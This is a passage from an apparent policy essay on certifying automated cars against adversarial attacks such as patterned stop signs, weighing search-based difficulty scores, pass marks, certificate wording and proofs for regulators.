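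*Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) proposes scoring a defence by how difficult it is to defeat. In its example, the attacker prints a pattern on a stop sign and can vary the pattern's strength, the sign's height and the three angles at which it is mounted. The defence compares the results of two object detectors with each other and with a map of known stop signs. If a disagreement suggests an attack, the defence alerts the driver and hands over control.

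Molina-Markham and colleagues compared this defence in simulation with a dummy that never raised an alert. The two scored similarly on some of the altered signs. A fixed test of only those signs could not have distinguished a working defence from none.

They then ran a search that used earlier results to choose the next sign to try. After 150 steps, it had found no sign that defeated the defence. Each simulation took about an hour, and all of them together took more than ten days. When a search like this fails, their method estimates how many attempts an attacker would need, but only for an attacker who searches in a similar way. They leave it to future work to measure how much of the range of possible signs a search has covered.

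The 150 failed steps are weak evidence of difficulty. If each step had a constant 2% chance of success, all 150 would fail about 5% of the time, and another 35 steps would have about an even chance of producing a success. Molina-Markham and colleagues also tested three of the signs with a real car in a car park. The scores differed from the simulated ones, but the signs ranked in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

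Unlike a pass mark, a difficulty score doesn't depend on an arbitrary budget, and it can show which of two failing products is worse. If the engineers find a patch that works in more than 5% of scenes after four days on one car and after 25 on another, the second car is harder to attack, though neither passes. But for cars that withstand the whole search, the score is only "more than 30 days". An approval authority also has to decide how many days are enough, which again sets a fixed budget. It would make sense to use the pass mark for approval and publish the difficulty score with it.

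### Known attacks and false comfort

A test that lists attack classes may encourage manufacturers to defend against those and neglect the rest. Leaving the design of each attack open partly solves this problem, but a manufacturer still has little reason to worry about projected light if the list contains only printed patches. The regulator could reserve part of the budget for any attack the engineers can think of. Failing to find an attack in this part would show very little, because nobody could say what the search covered. Any successful attack would still be a good reason to refuse approval and add its class to the list.

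A more serious problem is that buyers who see that the car passed "with 95% confidence" may think it is 95% secure. Singh stresses that a certificate of this kind gives no probability that the system is safe and doesn't show that an attack is absent. No test before approval can stop an attacker who waits until afterwards. Printing the full sentence on the certificate would help careful readers, but most people will only see the word "passed". The regulator could at least require advertisements that mention the result to state the search budget and the limit as well. Wording such as "up to one car in 20 may miss the sign, after a 30-day search" would be less likely to give buyers false comfort.

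Proofs would avoid some of these problems. They cover every attacker within the stated threat model, as *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) explains, so they don't weaken as searching for attacks gets easier. If a manufacturer has a proof for part of an attack class, the regulator should accept it for that part, and the engineers can spend their 30 days on the rest, which is still most of the problem because no proof covers a whole car from its sensors to its brakes.

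Rules about the manufacturer's process can apply to any vehicle, and they include monitoring that may reveal attacks nobody thought of before approval. But they don't specify how much searching is enough. The combined requirement could be part of the safety case and set a minimum amount of searching.

Manufacturers might all stop their own searches at the 30-day minimum. Publishing the difficulty score would give them a reason to continue, particularly if insurers used it to set prices.
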